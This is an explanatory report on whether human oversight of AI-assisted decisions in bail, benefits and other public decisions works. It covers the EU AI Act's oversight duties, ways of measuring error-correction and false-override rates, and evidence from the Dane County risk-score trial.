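# Does human oversight of AI-assisted decisions work in courts and public administration? The empirical evidence and what it means for the EU AI Act

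## What is human oversight, and what does the AI Act require of it?

Human oversight of AI means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Many laws let courts and public authorities use AI in decisions about bail, benefits, asylum or child protection only if such a person oversees it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in nearly all sectors, makes this condition a detailed legal duty. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for most of these systems.

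In a bail hearing, for example, a judge must decide whether a man arrested last night waits for his trial at home or in jail. The judge has perhaps ten minutes, the police report, the man's criminal record and a sheet showing a *risk score* of 5 out of 6. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an event is, in this case a missed court date or a new arrest. Software calculated this one from the man's age, earlier convictions and previously missed court dates. The sheet also includes a recommendation to detain him, but the judge is free to release him.

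Software of this kind is a *decision support system*: it gives a score, a recommendation or a draft, and a person formally decides. The judge, caseworker or other official who reviews the output is the *overseer*. On paper the two roles are separate. In practice the developers of the tool have already settled which facts count and how heavily, before the judge sees anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), put the consequence bluntly: if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect an automated one. (The EDPS is the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.)

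If the judge releases the man, that is an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. An override can be right or wrong. The judge may have learned that the man missed his last court date because he was in hospital, which the software could not take into account, or may simply have been swayed by the good impression the man made.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. *Selective adherence* means following a system's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A judge who distrusts young defendants might treat a high score as proof against a 19-year-old but disregard the same score for a 50-year-old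 man. This is harder to spot than automation bias because the judge's overall override rate could look normal.

Officials can frequently agree with a tool without showing automation bias. From 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, used a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed it. The EDPS describes this as a classic case of automation bias. But officers would also agree with the tool frequently if it were usually right, or if their judgments and its ratings were based on the same criminal record. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

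### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* (official online text as of 27 July 2026) assigns tasks to the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it, such as a court or a benefits agency. A *high-risk system* is one whose use the Act lists as high-risk and subjects to special duties. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Under this scheme, oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

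Article 14 does not specify how to measure "effectively". The EDPS defines oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or mitigating harm. This standard is demanding, because an overseer who reads every file carefully but never improves a decision would fail it. It is also not law, since the EDPS expressly declined to give a legal interpretation. A market regulator could interpret the word much less strictly and ask only whether the overseer has a usable screen, adequate instructions and the power to reject the system's output.

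Paragraph 3 describes two kinds of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the product, where this is technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which facts raised the score. The provider identifies others in advance for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that the judge reads the file before opening the score. A system may have either kind or both, but the provider must identify the measure in each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this division of responsibility unbalanced and concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This objection is persuasive in public administration, because a software company cannot reduce a court's caseload or give a caseworker more time per file.

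Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the judge with the bail score they come to roughly this:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The judge would need to know, for example, that the score takes no account of the man's new job.
- (b) Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Here the Act names automation bias outright, and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.
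- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A 5 might mean that three in ten defendants with similar records missed a hearing, which is a long way from a prediction that this man will.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This makes more sense for a machine in motion than for a number on a sheet of paper.

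A provider can supply all five abilities without anyone using them. Point (b), the oddest of the five, requires helping people stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply. It is an empirical question whether being aware of the bias makes a judge less subject to it. Article 14 also does not require overseers to catch any particular share of a system's mistakes.

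The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces from camera footage with a database. Under paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second officer who merely countersigns the first one's conclusion adds little. However, the two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and public authorities have most use for the technology in those fields.

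Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

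Staff can have formal authority to override a system but little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had the power to change the category. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An agency in that position would struggle to argue that its advisers had the "authority" and "support" required by Article 26(2), but an inspector who looked only at job descriptions might miss the problem.

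### Which court and government tools the duties cover

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. For software that is not part of a regulated product, the test is whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Four of the areas directly concern courts and public administration.

| Area of Annex III | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Essential public benefits and services (point 5(a)) | Evaluating whether a person is eligible; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits and services |
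| Law enforcement (point 6) | Assessing the risk that a person becomes a victim of crime; polygraphs and similar tools; evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of offending or reoffending; profiling in criminal investigations |
| Migration, asylum and border control (point 7) | Polygraphs and similar tools; risk assessment of people who seek to enter or stay; help in examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except when checking travel documents |
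| Administration of justice (point 8(a)) | Helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts; similar use in alternative dispute resolution |

The bail score fits under law enforcement. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems in that area include a risk assessment system for criminal courts that estimates the likelihood of recidivism or violent reoffending. It is less clear where a score for missed court dates alone would belong, since missing a hearing is not reoffending. Child protection has no entry of its own either, so a tool that ranks reports of neglect would have to fall under another entry, most plausibly the one on public services.

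Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system whose use is on the list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of a completed human activity; it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment; or it only performs a task that prepares for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, so the reoffending score does not qualify.

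The preparatory condition will probably be the most disputed. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* exempts software that sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. If the same software also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses the exemption, even if court staff review the recommendation. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims. A system that checks a judge's finished draft against the file for overlooked factual points can be exempt, as long as it does not suggest how to answer them. Speech-to-text software for hearings is not on the high-risk list at all, although the Commission accepts that transcription errors may enter the evidence and affect fundamental rights. In criminal cases, the Commission exempts software that collects and pre-sorts prior convictions and probation reports into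 a case file.

These boundaries are a sensible way to avoid regulating clerical software, but they also mean that some tools can affect what a judge reads without any duty of oversight under Article 14. If a pre-sorting tool leaves out a probation report, the judge sees a file that looks complete and has no output to question.

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. It counts under Article 6(3) only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement of finished work. Systems classified as high-risk must then meet the oversight requirement. The draft also addresses providers who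 might try to avoid the category by splitting one system into several modules that each look harmless. If the modules' joint output materially influences an individual decision, the Commission assesses them as a single system.

### When the duties start

The sections of the Act that contain Articles 6, 14 and 26 were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the sections apply from 2 August 2028.

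Systems already in use have more time to comply. If a system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model came onto the EU market, so a benefits office that buys a new copy of an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 can still rely on the later deadline. A separate rule covers AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and policing. According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, components in place before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030.

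*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), published while the postponement was still being negotiated, quotes the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calling the treatment of older systems "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who had helped to negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring tool sold before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. The 2030 date prevents this for courts and benefits offices, but it still leaves 32 months in which two agencies could use similar tools for the same decisions, with only one of them subject to Article 14.

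The amending regulation also weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. But Article 26(2) still requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence.

### The older rule on automated decisions

Human involvement in a decision mattered in European law well before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand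 human intervention and contest the result, and a law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. A separate 2016 directive sets a comparable rule for police and criminal courts, so it would cover the bail judge, while the GDPR would cover a benefits office.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so for years an organisation could hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the EU made this much harder in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score while the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost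 all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges reasoned that otherwise the two companies could split the process between them and leave the applicant without protection.

The case concerned a private loan, so applying it to a caseworker who reads a risk score is an argument by analogy, though a fairly strong one. If officials adopt the score nearly every time, a court may conclude that the score was the decision, even if an official was formally responsible for it. But whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score depends on how people use it, so a judge who wants to apply that test to a public authority needs evidence of how officials there actually behave. The EDPS recommends a precaution that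 fits the ruling: where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and organise oversight accordingly.

The AI Act and the GDPR both assume that a competent person with the right information and the power to say no will prevent harm or at least reduce it. The EDPS considers many common versions of this assumption too optimistic, and regards the mere presence of a human as unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Both positions need evidence, and both depend on two quantities: the *error-correction rate*, the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the *false-override rate*, the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. If the bail judge releases the people whom the tool wrongly marked as dangerous, and seldom departs from the tool when it is right, the assumption holds in that courtroom.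 If the judge's overrides do more damage than the errors they remove, the judge is making the decisions worse, even while meeting every condition in Articles 14 and 26.

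## How can one measure whether oversight works?

The override rate, the share of a tool's outputs that staff depart from, is the easiest figure to take from an authority's records, but one can learn very little from it alone. Suppose two benefits offices use the same tool to check claims. In each office, the tool produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and staff override 150.

Both offices would report the same override rate of 15%. In the first office, 50 of the overrides correct an error and the other 100 replace a right output with a wrong one. Fifty of the tool's errors remain and the staff have added 100, so the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. In the second office, 90 overrides correct an error and 60 introduce one. That leaves 10 of the tool's errors and 60 new ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7%.

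The general condition takes one line of algebra. Call the tool's error rate e, the error-correction rate h and the false-override rate f. Without oversight, a share e of all decisions is wrong. With oversight, the wrong decisions are the errors that staff missed, e·(1−h), plus the right outputs that they spoiled, f·(1−e). Oversight therefore lowers the error rate only if e·(1−h) + f·(1−e) < e, which simplifies to

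h·e > f·(1−e).

In the first office, h is 50% and f is 11% (100 of 900 correct outputs), so the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.10. In the second, h is 90% and f is 6.7%, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.06.

The condition gets harder to meet as tools improve. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. With h and f unchanged, the second office would raise the better tool's error rate from 2% to 6.7%. Staff whose overrides used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them after a software update improves the tool, unless they also override less often.

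The formula counts every error alike, which is rarely fair. A wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrong approval costs the office some money, so it makes sense to apply the formula to each kind of error separately and then weigh the results. Override rates also differ by direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that bail judges in a large US city overrode the tool in 18% of cases overall, but in 12% of those where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

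So far the comparison has been between a person with the tool and the tool alone. A court deciding whether to buy the tool needs to compare judges who use it with judges who don't. The two comparisons can give different results. If the tool alone errs in 10% of cases, the judge alone in 20% and the two together in 15%, the judge makes fewer errors with the tool, but still more than the tool makes alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects its errors. At the highest, called synergy, the person rejects wrong outputs and trusts right ones, up to the point where human and AI together outperform either alone and so do better in both comparisons.

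### Sensitivity and threshold

If an office makes too many bad overrides, its staff may be unable to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or they may be able to tell but override on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, distinguishes these two problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for oversight, in which the signal the overseer has to detect is an error in the system's output.

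In the basic version, the overseer feels some degree of suspicion about every output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the overseer cannot distinguish signal from noise (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The *threshold* is the degree of suspicion at which the overseer overrides an output. Lowering it raises both h and f, because the overseer then rejects more wrong and correct outputs alike.

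One can calculate d′ by converting h and f into positions on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. It is about 1.2 for the first office and about 2.8 for the second. With a sensitivity of 1.2, even the best threshold would reduce the first office's errors only from 100 to 95 per 1,000 outputs. Its staff would override about 19 outputs, correcting 12 wrong ones and spoiling 7 right ones. To do better, they would need information that the tool lacks, such as the claimant's letters.

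The on-screen warnings that providers might use to comply with Article 14 could make staff more suspicious of everything without making them better at spotting errors. In the first office, that would lower the threshold and do further damage.

Accuracy figures can conceal a shift in users' decision thresholds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two designs of a decision support system may lead to the same share of correct decisions while their users apply different thresholds and make different kinds of mistake. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this. In bail decisions, two courts could be equally accurate while one jails too many people and the other releases too many.

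### When nobody learns the right answer

To calculate h and f, someone must know which outputs were wrong, and people sometimes disagree about what "wrong" means. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring tool whose provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of fairness. This raises the question of whether an overseer at the company using the tool is bound by that test. Langer and colleagues likewise accept that one must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect unfair outputs.

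Decisions on benefits claims are often easier to assess, since a second reviewer can check them against the documents and the law. Bail decisions are harder to assess because they depend on what a defendant would do if released. The court finds out whether he returns for trial and whether the police arrest him again only if the judge releases him. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the outcome is visible only for people who were treated one way.

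| Tool recommends | Judge decides | What the court later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether both were right |
| Detain | Release | Whether the override was right |
| Release | Detain | Nothing about the override |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing about the shared decision |

It is therefore easy to check overrides that are more lenient than the software's recommendation, but impossible to check harsher ones. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved applicants the software would have refused, but there were no records when officers refused applicants the software would have approved, because no loan was made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems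 in Social Systems* (2025) finds this problem wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

Researchers cannot safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because judges see things that the records lack. Suppose 100 defendants have the highest score and a judge releases the 40 whose families came to court and offered them a place to live. If 10 of the 40 commit a new crime, the rate among the other 60, if released, could easily be higher than one in four. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this unrecorded information as a further complication in assessing whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions.

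One can instead calculate the best and worst cases by assuming first that no detained defendant would have offended or missed court if released, and then that all of them would have. When Angelova and colleagues did this, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

### Showing the recommendation in randomly chosen cases

One way to measure whether oversight works is to let chance decide whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation for even-numbered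 cases and decided the odd-numbered ones without it.

The judge had to choose between a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return, and cash bail. Two kinds of error are possible. A *missed crime* is a signature bond followed by a new crime. An *unnecessary cash bail* is a demand for money from someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. The preliminary counts show what a researcher can and cannot see:

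| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row of outcomes shows that the share of missed crimes is 1.07 percentage points lower with the PSA. The bottom row doesn't show how often cash bail was unnecessary, because nobody knows how many of those 238 people without the PSA and 243 with it would have offended on a signature bond. The judge's error rate without the PSA could therefore be anywhere from 22.4%, if all 238 would have offended, to 47.6%, if none would have.

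The difference in unnecessary cash bail between the two groups can still be calculated, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) showed. The case number decided who was in which group, so the share of "safe" people, meaning those who would commit no new crime on a signature bond, should be the same in both, apart from chance. This share can be called q. Every safe person received either a signature bond or an unnecessary cash bail. Safe people who received a signature bond made up 52.4% of cases without the PSA and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail made up q − 52.4% and q − 53.1%. Subtracting the first from the second cancels q and leaves a fall of 0.67 percentage points, calculated entirely from people whose outcomes are on record.

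Together, the two changes amount to about 1.7 points fewer errors with the PSA. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in a slightly updated version of the data. A court that cares more about one kind of error can do the same subtraction after multiplying the 0.67 by the weight it gives to unnecessary cash bail. D'Amour sees a practical benefit in stating that weight openly, since the two errors often hurt different people. In lending, for example, a default hurts the lender and a wrong refusal hurts the applicant.

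The proof assumes that the printout affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told the person that the tool had rated them dangerous and the person acted differently as a result. The proof also assumes that a judge's experience with the PSA in one case does not affect the next case. This assumption is less plausible, because the same judge sees the scores in about every other case. A judge could learn how the tool tends to score people and apply that knowledge when no scores are provided, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest in the study to make the assumption more credible, but a judge could still learn from one person's case and apply it to another's.

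The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, and a court could hardly have allowed one. Still, a computer can work out afterwards what the tool would have recommended in each case. Where the tool and the judge agree, they are equally accurate. Where they disagree, the outcome under a signature bond is on record only if the judge granted one. It is therefore unknown in the cases where the tool would have granted a signature bond but the judge demanded cash.

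Suppose that in 10% of all cases the judge detained a defendant whom the tool would have released. We can't observe whether these defendants would have committed a new crime if released. If all of them would have, these cases lower the tool's accuracy relative to the judge's by 10 percentage points, and if none would have, they raise it by 10. The comparison between AI alone and the judge therefore has a 20-point range of uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove, although combining the two groups of the trial narrows it somewhat. The comparison can still show which is more accurate when the tool is much harsher than the judge, because in most of their disagreements the judge then released the defendant and the outcome is known.

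### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Many courts would refuse to hide a score from judges at random. Angelova and colleagues developed a method for courts where every judge always sees the score. Their method instead uses chance variation in which judge is on duty. In the city they studied, about 60 bail judges worked in rotating shifts around the clock, so defendants arrested at the same time and place came before one judge or another more or less by chance.

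The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because judges' raw results also reflect how lenient they are. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will usually see more of them miss court or commit crimes than a judge who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. A judge who releases 80% is compared with a hypothetical court that releases the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but was more lenient, would perform the same as the algorithm in this comparison.

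The misconduct rate in the imaginary court cannot be observed directly, because real judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimated it by comparing how different judges treated low scorers. Suppose one judge released 80% of them and 12% of those released committed misconduct, while another released 90% and 14% of those released did. Because both judges saw comparable defendants, a line through these two points can be extended to estimate the rate for a judge who releases all low scorers, which is 16%. The real data cover dozens of judges, several of whom release nearly all low scorers, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the observed release rates.

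They then repeated this for many score cutoffs to match each judge with a version of the algorithm that had the same release rate, and subtracted that version's misconduct rate from the judge's. If 18% of the people our judge released committed misconduct, compared with 16% for the algorithm, her discretion added two percentage points. Because each judge's figure is noisy, they finally adjusted for sampling error and reported only the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm. This method estimated that 90% of judges did worse, whereas the simple bounds on that share ran from 0% to 98%.

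If the defendants whom even lenient judges detain are far more dangerous than the rest, a straight line will underestimate the risk of releasing them and make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues drew the line in several ways and got similar results. One version extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and set bounds for the remainder.

The other assumption is that judges are trying to prevent the misconduct being counted. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime could look unskilled if the count includes missed court dates. In this city, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and separate counts for each type of misconduct gave similar results. Few public decisions have such a narrow purpose. Angelova and colleagues warn that the approach is difficult to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals at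 once. It would also be difficult to apply to child protection workers, who have to weigh a child's safety against the harm of breaking up a family.

The method also cannot show what these judges would have decided without the tool. It compares judges using the tool with the tool alone, whereas the Dane County trial compares judges using the tool with judges deciding without it. Neither comparison yields h or f, because calculating either rate requires the total number of wrong recommendations, and many of these cannot be identified when the defendant is detained.

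### Planting errors on purpose

A more direct way to measure h is to plant errors and see who notices them. A *seeded error* is a known mistake in a test file, such as another man's conviction in a defendant's record. Since the tester knows the right answer, selective labels are not a problem. However, the method only works for mistakes of fact or law, because a tester cannot plant a wrong prediction about a real person's future.

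A good test includes clean files as well as files with errors. An official who rejected every output would score 100% on the files with errors, so clean files are needed to measure f. Two recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers differ in this respect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and could count hits and misses but not false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave the systems one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant.

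Choosing which errors to plant is difficult. In the psychology test, the first set was so basic that the AI models found them immediately, and creating good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Officials also have to notice missing information, for example when a tool's summary omits a probation report. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also acknowledges that its planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. A high h on a test therefore applies only to the kinds of error that the tester thought of.

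People who know they are being tested may try harder. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019), Hundl, Neuman and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which US forensic laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. Their own laboratory in Houston, Texas, now disguises its tests. A separate quality team invents a suspect, an address and an offence, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room. Because the cases are invented, an analyst's error does not send a real person to prison. Between 2015 and 2018 the team submitted 973 such samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

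Even a well-hidden test needs a rule for scoring inconclusive answers. In the Houston firearms section, where test cases were meant to make up about 5% of the workload, examiners made no false matches and wrongly ruled out no true ones. But *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports that they called about two in five comparisons with a definite answer "inconclusive". The laboratory accepted those answers as correct practice, partly because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. The same problem arises when a caseworker passes a doubtful file to a supervisor. Counting the referral as a detected error could make weak oversight look strong, while counting it as a missed error would penalise sensible caution.

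Planting errors can also change the behaviour being tested, because people are more likely to overlook things that are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only one display in ten. When the researchers added extra displays that contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the rare ones. In further experiments, the improvement came from the impression that targets were more common, and it applied mainly to targets like the planted ones. Searching for letters is very different from reading an asylum file. But if a tool errs in 2% of cases and a tester plants errors in 20%, the result will probably overstate the share of errors that staff catch in their normal work.

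Airports routinely test baggage screeners by projecting images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. The screener then learns immediately that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examined 600 such images because screeners had learned to recognise some of them as fakes, either from visual flaws or because the threats were in implausible places. If staff can tell that an error was planted, their response shows only that they can recognise a test.

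### Natural experiments and the laboratory

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control splits similar cases into groups. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not, and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. A cutoff can also create such groups. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

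These studies examine real judges deciding real cases, and many of the judges did not know that their work would later be studied. But a change in decisions does not prove that they improved. If a recommendation persuades a judge to release a defendant, researchers still have to find out whether release was right. They also cannot choose which cases receive the tool, so they have to argue that the cases with and without it were alike to begin with.

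Laboratory experiments have the opposite strengths. A researcher can give the same fictional file to 200 people, show half of them a wrong recommendation, and measure h and f exactly. Experiments are also the cheapest way to compare two screens or two sets of instructions. Much of what people believe about oversight rests on such work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the empirical research as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with proxy measures, and says researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

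Conditions in experiments differ widely from those in real bail hearings. Angelova and colleagues describe hearings of under five minutes, with judges who had generally made up their minds beforehand from the written report. A volunteer in an experiment has a quiet room and half an hour, and may also learn after each case whether the answer was right, which lets people work out when to distrust the tool. A judge learns what released defendants did weeks or months later, if at all, and never learns what detained defendants would have done.

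Stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant can blame the tool if things go wrong, but only if it recommended release. A student who risks a two-euro bonus has no need for such an excuse, so an experiment could find independent judgment where judges would defer to the tool. Experiments could also overstate deference, since a judge may read a file more carefully than someone paid by the hour to click through forty. Laboratory results are most convincing on questions of perception, such as whether people can find a mistake when they have time to look. They are a poor guide to how often officials will act on what they find.

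## What changes when judges are given a risk score?

The best evidence on how judges use risk scores in real bail and sentencing decisions comes from three places in the United States. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial on bail. Virginia introduced a score for criminal sentencing. Kentucky's courts had scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and a 2011 law required bail judges to consider the result. Judges in all three places could reject the advice. The tools were checklists that add up points, much simpler than most current AI systems, but judges still had to decide how much weight to give the output, as they would with AI.

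### Dane County: a small shift, no measurable benefit

The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors covering a person's age and criminal history, chiefly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or sex. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, converts these results into advice on bail and supervision. The formula also takes account of state law, local policy and the county's resources (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*), so another county could turn the same scores into different advice.

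In the trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge (officially a "commissioner" in Dane County) saw the printout only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues note that only the clerk who gave out the numbers knew which one came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the printout, so the measured effect includes any influence it had on their arguments. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

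PBS Wisconsin described a May 2018 hearing for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner thought it was a "close call" and followed the tool's recommendation to release him on a signature bond. Two months later the man came to court with no new crimes on his record, but in October he did not return as promised, so the case could be cited for or against the tool.

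Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of them, counting cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation. When the two differed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Showing judges the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net change in about one case in 18 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

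These shifts did not make the judge significantly more accurate overall or for any group defined by race or sex. Since the total share of people who had to post cash hardly changed, the shifts towards leniency and severity probably cancelled out.

If the tool had decided alone, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in missed crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were better overall if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed crime. Below that weight the results were inconclusive, and the tool did not outperform the judge at any weight they tried. They gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems have since overtaken, and its decisions were also too harsh. They then looked for a rule on when to show the judge the printout. The best rule showed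 it only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence, and would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

These figures come from interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases, in one county. The outcome measured is a new arrest, which leaves out crimes the police never detect and makes residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods look more dangerous. The bail decision also does not always determine who is jailed. Some people pay cash bail and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

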